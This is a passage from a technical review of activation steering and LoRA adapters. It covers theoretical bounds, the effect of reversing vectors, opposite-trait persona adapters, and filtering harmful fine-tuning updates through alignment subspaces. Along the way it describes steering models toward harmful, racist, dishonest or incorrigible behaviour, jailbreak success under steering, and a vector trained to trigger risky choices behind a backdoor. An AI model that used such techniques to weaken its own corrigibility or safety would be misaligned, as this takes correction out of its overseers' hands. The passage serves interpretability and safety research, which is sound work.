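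Here λ converts the coefficient into the size of the change at the model's last layer, and Δ is the margin by which that change separates aligned answers from misaligned ones. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight in the middle and flattens as it approaches -1 and +1. Since arctanh B is half the log-odds of an aligned answer, the bound on the log-odds rises linearly with the coefficient. With Δλ = 0.5, a model that starts at B₀ = -0.5 gives aligned answers 25% of the time, and a coefficient of 2.5 raises that to at least 80%.

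The theorem assumes that a flat boundary can separate the last-layer representations of aligned and misaligned answers, and that the steering vectors injected at all the layers add up to a change that points across it. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because if a push raises the score of every aligned answer relative to every misaligned one, aligned answers must become more likely. The theorem also gives the rate at which this happens. If reversing the sign of the coefficient r also reverses the last-layer change, the same argument gives an upper bound on alignment for negative r. Steering in opposite directions then has opposite effects, though they need not be equal in size.

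The second theorem bounds the probability of a correct answer to a question that has nothing to do with the behavior:

P(correct) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 - P₀)·a(1 - ε)(1 + λ²σ²β²r²/2)]

P₀ is the probability without steering, and a and β are constants that depend on the question. The key assumption is that steering randomly changes the scores of the T most likely answers, both right and wrong, with variance σ². Less likely answers share the remaining probability ε.

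An example with two equally likely wrong answers shows why r appears only as a square. Suppose a push raises one wrong answer's score by x, lowers the other's by x, and leaves the right answer's score alone. The wrong answers' combined weight rises from 2 to eˣ + e⁻ˣ, which is about 2 + x² for small x. Reversing the push swaps the two wrong answers and leaves the total unchanged. The damage is therefore an even function of the push, while the gain in the steered behavior is mainly odd. Doubling a small push roughly doubles the gain and quadruples the damage, which is why Wolf and colleagues recommend moderate steering.

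The second bound is loose near r = 0, where it lies above the model's true accuracy because the constant a was at most 0.5 in the paper's experiments. With a = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and the paper's fitted values of λσβ (0.33 to 0.66), the bound drops below the unsteered accuracy only when |r| exceeds a threshold between 2.4 and 4.7. For smaller pushes, the theorem allows accuracy to rise. The bound also holds only with probability 1 - 2/T, which is 80% for ten answers. The case for equal damage in both directions near zero therefore rests on measurements.

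Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B, which has no alignment training, toward harmless and non-racist answers, and steered its chat version toward harmful and racist ones. The behavior scores followed a tanh curve, and a steering coefficient of 2.5 was enough to take them from negative to positive. With the same vectors, the probability of correct answers to exam questions in law, genetics and computer science fell roughly as a parabola, and coding performance peaked near zero. The fitted values of Δλ were 0.5 to 3, but direct estimates from the last layer were only 0.1 to 0.4, so the theory predicts the shape of the curve better than its steepness.

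The first theorem treats every answer as either aligned or misaligned, so the framework cannot represent steering that makes both more common. The second theorem covers only abilities unrelated to the steered behavior, which excludes steering toward deliberate error. That steering would change accuracy directly, and the effect should reverse when the steering's sign is flipped.

### Preference and the ability to answer at all

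The split into preference and utility that Xu and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026 removes the first limit, because a matched pair of opposite answers can gain or lose probability together. They tested it on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, with psychopathy, power-seeking and ten concepts from a steering benchmark called AxBench. They then fitted two formulas to the curves, where m is the multiplier:

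- preference log-odds = (km + q)·D(m) + b
- utility log-odds = u·D(m) + w

The function D(m) represents how well the rest of the network can still process the activation, and it shrinks as steering moves the activation away from the region the model normally uses. The constant k measures how strongly steering affects the preference, q reflects the starting preference, and b, u and w are fitted constants.

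If D(m) is the same for both signs, the term km·D(m) is odd and the term q·D(m) is even. A large push in either direction would then weaken a model's strong initial preference, because D shrinks. An honest model could therefore look less honest at both signs even if neither direction points specifically toward lying.

The formulas fit closely, with R² (the share of variation a formula accounts for) above 0.95 in most settings and a low of 0.83 for one LoRA adapter on psychopathy. But Xu and colleagues give D(m) three parameters for each sign, which brings the preference formula to nine. A formula that flexible would fit many smooth curves, so the fits support the description of the curves more than the proposed mechanism.

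Xu and colleagues also found that small pushes, positive or negative, can raise utility slightly, which they take to mean that the unsteered model is not always at peak utility. This leaves a little room for a push to raise the probabilities of both opposite answers, provided the gain in utility outweighs the shift in preference. They do not report whether this ever happened. A tiny push could not do it if utility peaked exactly at zero steering, because utility would be flat there and the shift in preference would lower the probability of the disfavored answer.

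Their own training method, SPLIT, is designed to find something similar. One part of its objective makes both the positive and the negative answer more probable, and the other widens the gap between them. With steering vectors on Gemma, SPLIT scored 1.85 out of 2 for expressing AxBench concepts, compared with 1.70 for the best competing method and 1.16 for a plain difference of averages. On the psychopathy test, accuracy was 50% without steering, 53% with the difference of averages, and 99% with SPLIT. A vector computed from the right contrast can therefore have almost no effect, and reversing such a vector is a weak test.

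### Angle and norm

Adding a vector changes both the angle and the length (norm) of an activation. If the activation has length n and cosine similarity c to the unit steering vector, adding α times that vector gives a squared length of n² + 2αnc + α² and a cosine similarity of (nc + α) divided by the new length.

If c, the cosine between the activation and the direction, starts at zero, steering forward and backward with equal coefficients lengthens the activation equally and changes c by equal and opposite amounts. If c starts at another value, these changes are no longer symmetric. For an activation of length n = 10 with c = 0.3, steering forward with a coefficient of 5 raises c by 0.34, to 0.64, while steering backward lowers it by 0.51, to -0.21. This effect alone could account for some of the asymmetry in published steering curves.

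Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether a concept is encoded in an activation's angle or its length, using seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Simple classifiers recognized the concepts about as well from activations scaled to length 1 as from the originals. Classifiers given only the length did little better than chance, so the concept is mostly encoded in the angle.

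The length of an activation affects stability. When Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations to a cosine of 0.7 with the steering vector, also making them 20% longer improved perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text) by a factor of about 1.8 and changed scores on the target concept by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Growth in length is therefore not the source of the damage. They suggest that a strongly expressed concept crowds out the other information in an activation of fixed length. The part of the activation perpendicular to the steering vector has 71% of the total length at a cosine of either 0.7 or -0.7, so crowding would be another source of equal damage in both directions. They tried only positive targets, so this prediction is untested for negative ones.

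### Single traits at both signs

Steering sycophancy follows the usual pattern, in which reversing the sign of the coefficient reverses the effect. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares a vector built to point toward sycophancy with vectors for critical and conformist personas and with ten random vectors. The critical persona vectors reduced sycophancy at positive coefficients, and the sycophancy vector reduced it at negative ones. There was no sign that both directions increase sycophancy. The random vectors' effects also changed with the coefficient. On Gemma, the effects of the critical persona vectors fell outside the range of the random vectors by a coefficient of +1000, while on Qwen some conditions had already degraded at ±500.

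*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) steers models toward and away from corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. It tests steering coefficients from -2 to 2, then works in the range where the effect keeps rising with the coefficient, so positive and negative coefficients cannot both raise the trait there. Steering toward incorrigibility had a strong effect, while steering toward corrigibility had a smaller one because the models were already highly corrigible.

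Reversing a steering vector can also reverse its side effects. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) measures how often attacks get harmful answers out of a model steered toward some other behavior. A sycophancy vector made attacks succeed more often, while a vector for anti-LGBTQ views made them succeed less often. Applying the vectors with a coefficient of -1.5 reversed these effects roughly symmetrically, although one type of attack produced lopsided curves in larger Qwen models. Removing the part of the vector that lay along the model's refusal direction made the curves smoother, which suggests that this part caused much of the effect.

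The closest result to an increase regardless of sign comes from a protein language model. *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models* (2025) takes neurons labeled with "high" or "low" values of a property and multiplies their activations by negative numbers. This fully reversed the effect of positive steering on a measure of how strongly a protein repels water, but its effect on a measure of instability had no clear direction. Negatively steering either the "low" or the "high" neurons increased molecular weight.

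If amplifying the "high" neurons also increases weight, as their label implies, then positive and negative multipliers both increase it. But the multipliers went as far as -10, and disrupting the model that much might favor heavier proteins no matter which neurons were changed. Applying the same multipliers to random neurons would show whether it does.

### Vectors and examples that move the wrong way

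A vector can detect a concept very well and point toward the examples that contain it, yet reliably suppress the concept when added and promote it when subtracted. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) calls such vectors "inverted-steering vectors". The definition requires the effect to be roughly monotonic over a range of coefficients on both sides of zero, at strengths that leave the output intact. The effect is therefore odd, but with the wrong sign. This breaks the assumption behind the first theorem of Wolf and colleagues, since a vector that separates positive from negative examples inside the network need not favor the positive answers at the output.

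Reversed vectors may be fairly common in small models. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steers two reasoning models along 53 mathematical concepts, using prompts that do not involve those concepts. It measures the effect by running the finished text through the unsteered model and projecting the activations onto the concept vector. By this measure, 48 of the 53 vectors moved their own concept in the intended direction in the 32-billion-parameter model, but only 36 did in the 7-billion-parameter model.

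That readout can be misleading. On texts about a narrower concept, subtracting the vector for a broader concept raised the broader concept's readout, even though subtraction is unlikely to make a text more about that concept. With a coefficient of 1.3, 94% of the words in the output were connectives such as "so" and "therefore", which random directions did not produce. Strong steering can therefore fail in a way specific to the vector without expressing the concept.

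Even a vector that works on average moves some examples the wrong way. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied this with 36 two-choice datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat. Two measurements predicted how reliable a vector would be: how closely the differences from individual training pairs lined up with it, and how well the positive and negative examples separated along it. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior.

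Averages can hide questions that move the wrong way. Suppose a vector adds 2 to the log-odds of the behavior on half the questions and subtracts 1 on the other half, and that reversing it reverses every effect. The average effects are +0.5 and -0.5, so the vector appears to control the behavior in both directions, yet the same half of the questions moved the wrong way in both tests. Recording the effect on each question at both signs would distinguish these questions from ones where the vector and its reverse have the same effect.

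A different problem is that the effect can follow an inverted U, rising and then falling as steering gets stronger. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (an earlier title of *What Can We Actually Steer?*), found this pattern across 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B. Style cues and personas such as pirates reached the highest peaks, at modest steering coefficients. Personality traits and misaligned behaviors peaked lower and declined sooner, while a few formatting habits benefited from stronger steering. Across all trials, coherence averaged 49 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting.

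All the coefficients were positive, so these curves don't show the effect of subtracting the vector. The contrast was also loosely defined, since the negative prompts could elicit opposite or neutral behavior. Bas and Novak found that a larger set of contrasting examples allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed, so part of the downturn probably comes from noise in the vector.

### Training a vector to work in both directions

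Simple vectors do not reverse reliably, but one can train an intervention to reverse. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) uses 800 pairs of unfinished prompts that differ only in the word "honest" or "dishonest", and the model does not complete them. An adapter rotates and rescales the main input and output patterns of the model's weight matrices by an amount that depends on a coefficient of +1 or -1. This changes weights rather than activations, but the training signal comes from activations.

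The main training objective rewards the adapter when the two coefficients shift the difference between "honest" and "dishonest" activations in opposite directions. One penalty keeps the text coherent by limiting how far word probabilities may move. Another requires the model's preference between the two prompts' continuations to rise at one coefficient and fall at the other. Training therefore partly builds in the opposite responses to the two coefficients. Success shows that two-way control is possible, but not how often an ordinary direction would provide it.

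The test uses 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas in which honesty competes with values such as loyalty. For each, Clark records the log-odds of answering "yes" at steering coefficients of -1, 0 and +1, and counts how many answers flip. Counting flips avoids mistaking a stronger version of the same answer for success. If a model's log-odds are -1 without steering, -2 at one coefficient and -1.8 at the other, steering in both directions has only strengthened its "no". This is an even effect, as defined in the first section, and counts as no flips. In early trials, optimizing the change in log-probability often had this result.

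The summary score, Steering F1, subtracts flips in the wrong direction from flips in the right one and penalizes flips on control questions, such as arithmetic or a favorite color. On Gemma-3-1B, 29.9% of honesty answers flipped correctly, 1.9% flipped the wrong way, and 47.0% of control answers flipped. The net gain is 28.0%, so precision is roughly 28/(28 + 47), or 37%, and recall is 28%. Their harmonic mean is 32%, close to the reported score of 31.2, which also weights flips by the model's confidence. Simple prompts scored 4.5, prompts written by another model 13.0, and ordinary activation addition 0. The method has by far the highest score, but its steering is imprecise because it flips nearly half the control answers.

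The results for another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, can be split into odd and even parts. For prompting, +1 means telling the model to be honest and -1 means telling it to be dishonest. The scores are log-ratios toward the labeled answer.

| Questions | Method | -1 | 0 | +1 | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | AntiPaSTO | -0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| Honesty | Prompting | -0.4 | 0.3 | -0.4 | 0.0 | -0.7 |
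| Math (control) | AntiPaSTO | -0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Math (control) | Prompting | -0.1 | 0.0 | -0.5 | -0.2 | -0.3 |
| Preferences (control) | AntiPaSTO | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| Preferences (control) | Prompting | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | -0.4 | -0.2 |

The two opposite prompts lowered the honesty score by the same amount, so their effect is entirely even. Clark attributes this to the model resisting attempts to give it a persona. The adapter's effect on honesty reverses, but its odd part is larger on both sets of control questions than on honesty. Some change on the math questions makes sense, since a dishonest model might well give wrong answers. A change on the favorite-color questions makes less sense, and the adapter may partly be shifting the model toward particular answer options regardless of the question.

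Results also depend heavily on the random starting point, or seed. Across three seeds, the standard deviation for honesty on Gemma-3-1B was 5.3 points. The method averaged higher than both kinds of prompting on five of six values, but prompts written by another model scored higher on courage. Its average for friendliness was 12.8, with a standard deviation of 15.1. Most seeds failed on models above 4 billion parameters. The best exploratory run on Gemma-3-12B reached 43.9, while Llama-3.1-8B reached only 9.4, compared with 19.9 for prompting.

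Steering against a trained behavior often degraded the text faster than steering with it. Most of the imbalance on individual questions came from the random starting point of training, since Clark found over 500 runs that only 8% of questions were consistently easier to move in the same direction across seeds. An imbalance on a single question is therefore weak evidence that some values are harder to steer against than others. The Qwen3 models were an exception in aggregate, moving more easily toward dishonesty by 0.9 to 2.3 units of log-odds. A claim that one direction is inherently easier should be tested over several training runs.

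## LoRA adapters trained for opposite traits

Reversing a vector shows what its exact negative does, but not what change training for the opposite trait would produce. Two adapters trained separately, one to make a model more neurotic and one to make it calmer, need not be each other's negatives. They may have a good deal in common, and one would look in that common part for a change that improves both a behavior and its opposite.

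*Persona Cartography* (2026) describes LoRA adapters trained to shift the Big Five personality traits, with one amplifier and one suppressor for each trait, plus a control adapter meant to leave all five unchanged. The researchers ran the full set of tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Sun and colleagues used for their personality vectors, and repeated parts of the work on five Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

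### How the team built and scored the adapters

Each adapter starts from a "constitution", a short first-person description of a character that is high or low in one trait and does not vary on the other four. A teacher model, GLM-4.5-Air, writes two answers to each question, one to prefer and one to reject. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the adapter to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. A second stage trains the adapter to imitate text in which the model reflects on its character and talks to itself.

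The team also tried having the teacher write only the preferred answers and taking the rejected ones from the model being trained. They found that having the teacher write both gave cleaner directions and made amplifiers and suppressors more likely to move a trait in opposite directions.

A multiple-choice questionnaire measured how each model described itself. Language-model judges, calibrated against a human-validated panel, rated how strongly its writing showed each trait. Both measures are closer to measuring how often a model shows a trait than how well it can show it, since neither involved telling a model to act as neurotic as it could.

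### Reversing an adapter

*LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman, 2025) multiplies the adapter's update BA by a scaling factor γ. Changing γ from 1 to -1 reverses the adapter exactly. Flipping the sign of B alone would do the same, but flipping the signs of both B and A would change nothing, because the two minus signs cancel.

Each of the ten adapters moved its own trait in the intended direction, and by more than it moved the other traits. The effect grew fairly steadily with the scaling factor. Reversing the amplifiers suppressed their traits, and reversing the suppressors amplified theirs. The result for reversed suppressors is more surprising, because Sun and colleagues found the opposite on the same Llama model, where subtracting their low-trait vectors lowered every trait.

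The most concrete case is neuroticism in Gemma-3-27B, a model that expresses distress when it can't solve a puzzle. In one transcript it pleads for the nightmare to stop. In the test, the model received impossible problems over eight turns, and a judge scored its frustration. The adapter trained to amplify neuroticism raised frustration, and the one trained to suppress it lowered frustration. Each adapter, when reversed, acted much like the other.

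The weights showed the same opposition. When the team flattened each Llama adapter into a single vector, every amplifier had a negative cosine similarity with its suppressor. The frustration results come from a different model, so we can't tell from them how closely the Llama adapters' behavior follows these cosines.

### A shared part and a trait part

The split behind contrastive weight steering applies here too. Write the amplifier's update as s + t and the suppressor's as s - t, where s is the shared part and t is the trait part. If the two updates have equal length, s and t are at right angles, and the cosine similarity between the updates is

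(|s|² - |t|²) / (|s|² + |t|²)

Suppose there are only two weights and the trait part is always t = (0, 1). The table varies the shared part.

| Shared part s | Amplifier s + t | Suppressor s - t | Cosine similarity | Amplifier minus suppressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, -1) | -0.6 | (0, 2) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, -1) | 0 | (0, 2) |
| (2, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, -1) | 0.6 | (0, 2) |
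| (3, 0) | (3, 1) | (3, -1) | 0.8 | (0, 2) |

The trait part is the same in every row, yet the adapters look opposed in the first row and nearly identical in the last. A high cosine similarity between adapters for opposite traits is therefore no evidence that they have the same effect on the trait. It may only mean that their shared part is large. All five pairs in *Persona Cartography* had negative cosines, so the trait part was longer than the shared part in each, but the shared part could still be sizable.

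Subtracting one adapter from the other leaves 2t in every row, which also recovers the sign. In the third row, the two adapters have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to each other, but their similarities to the difference (0, 2) are 0.45 for the amplifier and -0.45 for the suppressor. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* uses the same kind of subtraction on fine-tunes to make "evil" directions. With a few odd exceptions, an update's cosine similarity to such a direction predicted whether the update came from training data that makes models broadly misaligned.

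Comparing the suppressor with a reversed amplifier is a way to measure the shared part, s. The suppressor is s - t and the reversed amplifier is -s - t, so they have the same trait part and differ by exactly 2s. If the two behave alike on a test, either s has little effect on that test or something is hiding the effect, such as a score already near its floor.

### Evidence for the shared part

The best evidence that the ten adapters share something is that the control adapter also changed behavior, even though its constitution contained instructions not to vary on any of the five traits. In one test, a user wrongly told Llama that it had made a mistake, and the control adapter changed how often Llama apologized almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did. Someone who compared the amplifier only with the original model could easily attribute the change to agreeableness, when most of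 it comes from the training procedure.

The control adapter also affected frustration in Gemma, but it isn't a pure sample of s. The team points out that an instruction not to vary in personality may itself change how a model responds.

A second piece of evidence, a principal component analysis, is weaker than it looks. The team ran it on eleven points, the ten Llama adapters and the original model at zero. In the first four components, amplifiers and suppressors fell on opposite sides of the original model. The last component cleanly separated the original model from all ten adapters, which suggests that the procedure adds a bias every time.

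But the clean separation is very little evidence of a shared part, because ten adapters with nothing in common would show it too. Suppose their updates have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the original model is an eleventh point at zero. The analysis then gives nine components of equal variance and a last component with one eleventh of that variance. On that last component, every adapter has the same value (about 0.32) and the original model is at zero.

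The team also tried to improve the trait adapters by shifting them along this component, but the adapters lost their traits. This suggests that the component contains more than unwanted effects of the training procedure.

Some of what adapters share comes from the model they modify. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) finds that cosine comparisons can identify the model an adapter was trained on, even across different tasks. A harder test was to detect whether a mixture of two, four or seven adapters contained a particular one. The decoy mixtures replaced that adapter with an independently trained one of the same size, for the same model and task. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the best score detected only about half of the mixtures that contained the adapter. So a positive cosine between an amplifier and a suppressor may partly reflect that both were trained on Llama.

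### When opposite adapters have the same side effect

Reversing a trait can also reverse its side effects. In Llama, lowering agreeableness made the model comply with more harmful requests. Raising it made jailbreaks succeed less often, but also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

The team found an exception with initiative, a trait they had discovered from the model's own behavior. They generated 2,500 conversations of 15 turns each, followed each with a 72-item questionnaire, and used factor analysis to find which answers tended to go together. The four resulting factors were tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. They trained one adapter to amplify initiative and another to suppress it. The amplifier raised initiative, the suppressor had a weaker and less specific effect, and both lowered epistemic caution.

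This is the closest *Persona Cartography* comes to a change that has the same effect at both ends of a scale, but the shared effect is on caution, rather than an increase in both initiative and its opposite. The two adapters are also separate updates, not one update and its exact reverse, so they can't by themselves establish an even effect in the sense used so far.

The shared part s may lower caution, in which case a reversed adapter, which contains -s, should raise it, at least for small changes. Or almost any sizable change to the weights may make this model less cautious, in which case the reversed adapters should lower caution too. Running both initiative adapters at a scale of -1 would help distinguish these explanations, and it would take little work because the adapters already exist.

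### Why the training method matters

When the rejected answers didn't come from the teacher, amplifiers and suppressors no longer appeared on opposite sides of the original model in the leading components. The first training step may explain why.

Let c be the change in the weights that makes a model write like the teacher, and let d be the change that moves it toward the high end of the trait. Training the model to imitate the teacher's high-trait answers then moves the weights along c + d, and training it on the low-trait answers moves them along c - d. Both updates include c, the shared part, because both sets of answers are in the teacher's style.

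DPO updates a model along the gradient for the preferred answer minus the gradient for the rejected one. If the same teacher writes both answers and the rejected one shows the opposite trait, the two gradients are roughly c + d and c - d, where c comes from the teacher's style and d from the trait. The adapter trained to amplify the trait then gets (c + d) - (c - d) = 2d, and the one trained to suppress it gets -2d. The style cancels, so the two adapters' updates start out exactly opposed.

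If the model under training generates the rejected answers, c reappears in both adapters' updates. Raising the probability of a model's own typical outputs has, on average, no first-order effect on its weights, because the model already produces them at the target frequency. The rejected answers therefore contribute roughly nothing at the first step. The amplifier's update follows c + d and the suppressor's follows c - d, as in imitation, so both adapters learn to sound like GLM.

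This argument applies only to the first step. The second stage of training, imitation in a format common to all the adapters, probably reintroduces a shared component. This may partly explain why the control adapter has such noticeable effects.

Work on reasoning supports the idea that the training objective affects the direction as much as the data does. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues) compares six objectives used to train the same model on the same data. Plain imitation and two variants that filter examples or weight them by reward produced nearly the same update, with cosine similarities of at least 0.97. DPO's update was at right angles to these. The DPO model was also the only one that was meaningfully more accurate, scoring 93.5% on grade-school math problems compared with 87% to 88%. In the terms used here, an angle that wide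 would mean c is much longer than d, so imitation mostly follows what the two kinds of answer have in common. Reasoning and personality may differ in this respect.

The same account could explain the conflict with Sun and colleagues, who trained by imitation on example dialogues and got ten vectors that all pointed partly the same way. The two projects also used different data and different kinds of update, which could contribute to the conflict. Settling the question would require training both ways on the same pairs of answers.

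### Adapters that differ between training runs

Even two adapters for the same trait can point in quite different directions. The model card for persona-shattering-lasr's *20Feb n+ (neuroticism-increasing) LoRA adapters* describes four training runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same data and settings but different random seeds. The four adapters had almost equal lengths, but their average cosine similarity was only about 0.12 with each other and about 0.03 with neuroticism-decreasing adapters.

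It makes more sense to compare the similarity of 0.03 between opposite adapters with 0.12 than with 1, because similarity reaches only 0.12 even when the trait is identical. The low value therefore doesn't show by itself that opposite adapters are unrelated. Suppose each update is s ± t plus a run-specific part, where s is shared by both traits, the sign of t depends on the trait, and the run-specific parts are orthogonal to each other and to s and t. As shares of squared length, |s|² + |t|² is then 0.12 and |s|² - |t|² is 0.03, so the shared part accounts for 7.5%, the trait part for 4.5%, and the run-specific part for the other 88%. Without the run-specific part, the cosine between opposite adapters would be about 0.25.

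So these adapters are more alike than opposed, unlike the five pairs in *Persona Cartography*. The card doesn't give the training objective, so we can't tell whether imitation is the reason. The estimate is also rough because it assumes the neuroticism-decreasing adapters vary between runs as much as the others do.

Some of the variation comes from LoRA's random initialization of one of its two thin matrices. At the rank of 4 used here, different seeds start with almost no overlap. LoRA's initialization can't be the whole cause, because Wang and colleagues (2025) also trained plain steering vectors for Gemma 3 12B several times on the same numerical function and got vectors with low cosine similarity to each other. It is therefore best to compare opposite adapters over several seeds each, with same-trait pairs as the baseline, since a single cosine near zero is weak evidence against opposition.

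### One line, but which way along it?

The part of an adapter that produces a trait can be very simple. *Persona Cartography* normally used rank-64 adapters but found that the traits remained strong even at rank 1, where an adapter can change each matrix's output only along one line.

The single-layer adapters that Wang and colleagues studied also pushed along nearly a single line, despite having rank 64. The cosines were close to 1 in absolute value, so an adapter could in principle still raise caution on one prompt and lower it on the next.

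Other results from the same experiments suggest that the sign was mostly stable, at least on text like the training data. The average vector that matched the adapter in early layers was computed from the adapter's pushes on a training example, each scaled to length 1. If a quarter of the pushes had pointed the other way, the average would have been half as long, and if half had, it would have been about zero and could hardly have matched the adapter. For an adapter trained on safe choices, the average vector favored words such as "cautious" and "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, though "clarinet" was also in the top ten.

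They also trained steering vectors directly, which fixes the sign of the push. Outside the backdoor tasks, these did as well as the adapters or better, so those tasks didn't require a push that changes sign. However, the team gave the vectors some advantage by adding them only at the last word position before the answer or only at the code name of the function or city being learned, depending on the task. Neither result shows that an adapter pushes the same way throughout a conversation, or on text far from its training data.

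OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a short program that changed the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model, to stop it from repeating itself in math problems. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu et al., 2026) shows that the edit pushes activations along one fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations, so the push can change sign. Training a "sensing vector" to set the strength, while keeping the direction fixed, improved the edit further, which suggests that how the strength varies matters.

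A test of opposites should record the signed strength of an adapter's push on prompts that call for each behavior. Suppose an adapter pushes along an honesty direction with strength +2 when a user asks for the truth and -2 when a user asks for a lie. It would improve both behaviors, and the absolute cosine between the two pushes would be 1. But the effect would not be even in the adapter's sign, since reversing the adapter would make the model worse at both.

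Even a steering vector added with a fixed sign can have opposite effects in different contexts. Wang and colleagues trained a model to choose risky options when a trigger appeared in the prompt and safe options otherwise. Training a single vector, always added at the last word position with the same sign, produced this behavior almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. Their preliminary explanation is that the vector changes what the last position attends to, so that it picks up a signal toward risk when the trigger is present. The vector had opposite effects in the two contexts only because the team trained it to.

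## Projecting useful and harmful updates onto alignment directions

Adapters trained for opposite traits can share much of their weight change, and so can updates that aren't opposites. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the weight change that turns a base model into a safer chat model with the changes from later training on math or on harmful answers. The leading directions of the safety change accounted for more of the effect of both kinds of later training than random directions did. Their measurements ignore sign, so they don't show whether math training and harmful training move the weights the same way along those directions.

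### The alignment update and its parts

The study covers five open models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B. Each comes as a base model and as an aligned version that its developers trained to follow instructions. The alignment update Δ_A is the aligned weights minus the base weights. It includes every change the developers made to the weights between the two releases, so safety is only part of it.

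A singular value decomposition writes each matrix of this update as a sum of simple pieces, with the largest first:

Δ_A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a direction in the layer's output, the matching v is the input pattern that triggers it, and σ is the size of the piece. Ponkshe and colleagues used the first k output directions as the "alignment subspace" and varied k from 1% to 99% of the matrix's smaller dimension. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, 25% means 1,024 directions.

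They then fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 math word problems, and separately on 4,000 harmful questions and answers from a dataset called BeaverTails. If U_k is the matrix whose columns are the first k output directions, P_k = U_kU_kᵀ projects onto the subspace and splits each new update Δ_T in two:

- the part inside the subspace, P_kΔ_T
- the part outside it, (I - P_k)Δ_T

Adding only one part to the aligned model shows how much of the training's effect comes from that part. The team measured math ability by accuracy on GSM8K, and harmfulness by having GPT-4o-mini score answers to 500 harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5. For comparison, they also projected onto k output directions picked at random from the alignment update, and onto k directions from a random matrix.

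### Keeping only the leading directions

All three kinds of subspace kept about the same share of each update's squared length, and that share grew linearly with k. The updates from math training and harmful training were not concentrated in the leading alignment directions. With half of the directions, the kept parts still differed in their effects. "Random half" means directions picked at random from the alignment update.

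| Model | Math %, aligned | Leading half | Random half | Full update | Harm, aligned | Leading half | Random half | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47 | 55 | 53 | 61 | 1.55 | 1.92 | 1.78 | 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61 | 65 | 64 | 72 | 1.47 | 1.81 | 1.62 | 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74 | 76 | 74 | 81 | 1.30 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 2.12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13 | 25 | 23 | 36 | 2.80 | 3.51 | 3.37 | 4.07 |
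| Llama 2 7B | 20 | 26 | 25 | 30 | 1.74 | 2.61 | 2.09 | 3.41 |

Projecting onto the leading half of the directions has a larger effect than projecting onto the random half in every row, for both math and harm. Ponkshe and colleagues say that the leading directions "amplify" useful and harmful behavior equally. This amplification can only be relative to random directions, because no projection had a larger effect than the full update.

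"Equally" is also too strong, because the leading half's advantage over the random half was larger for harmfulness than for math. On average, the leading half carried 47% of the full update's gain in math and the random half carried 33%, a gap of about 14 points. For harmfulness, the figures were 54% and 32%, a gap of about 22 points. The control built from a random matrix gives similar gaps of 12 and 24 points.

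The math result is also less certain. The advantage is one or two percentage points in each model, and the standard error of a single score near 50% is 1.4 points on a test of about 1,300 questions. One model's advantage could easily be due to chance, though chance is less likely to produce an advantage in all five. Qwen2.5 7B gained nothing in math with only the leading quarter, but gained one point with a random quarter.

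Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the tests on versions of the two Llama models that they had trained for safety themselves. This design is cleaner because the update contains little besides safety training, but the training didn't make the models very safe. The models scored 3.41 and 3.54 for harmfulness before any harmful fine-tuning, compared with 2.80 and 1.74 for the developers' aligned versions, and solved only about 3% of the math problems. The leading directions still did slightly better than random ones at the halfway point, though the models had little safety to lose.

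### Filtering a contaminated update

To test whether a defender could remove the harmful part of an update and keep the rest, Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update inside the alignment subspace. As they removed more directions, math accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Removing leading directions lowered math accuracy faster than removing random ones, but did not selectively reduce harmfulness.

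The paper's text treats the table for this experiment as showing the effect of removing a fraction of the directions, but according to the caption, it shows the effect of keeping that fraction. The caption must be correct, because removing only 1% of the directions should leave harmfulness near the fully contaminated model's score. For Qwen2.5 3B, that score is 1.99, but the table lists 1.49 at 1%, close to the aligned model's 1.47, and 1.83 at 99%.

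The kept parts support the same conclusion. With only the leading half of the directions, the models retained on average about 40% of the gain in math and 38% of the rise in harmfulness. The models varied a lot. Both Llamas retained half of the math gain and 31% of the rise in harmfulness, while Qwen2.5 7B retained 14% and 45%. Qwen's 14% is a single percentage point of math accuracy, so I wouldn't read much into the contrast.

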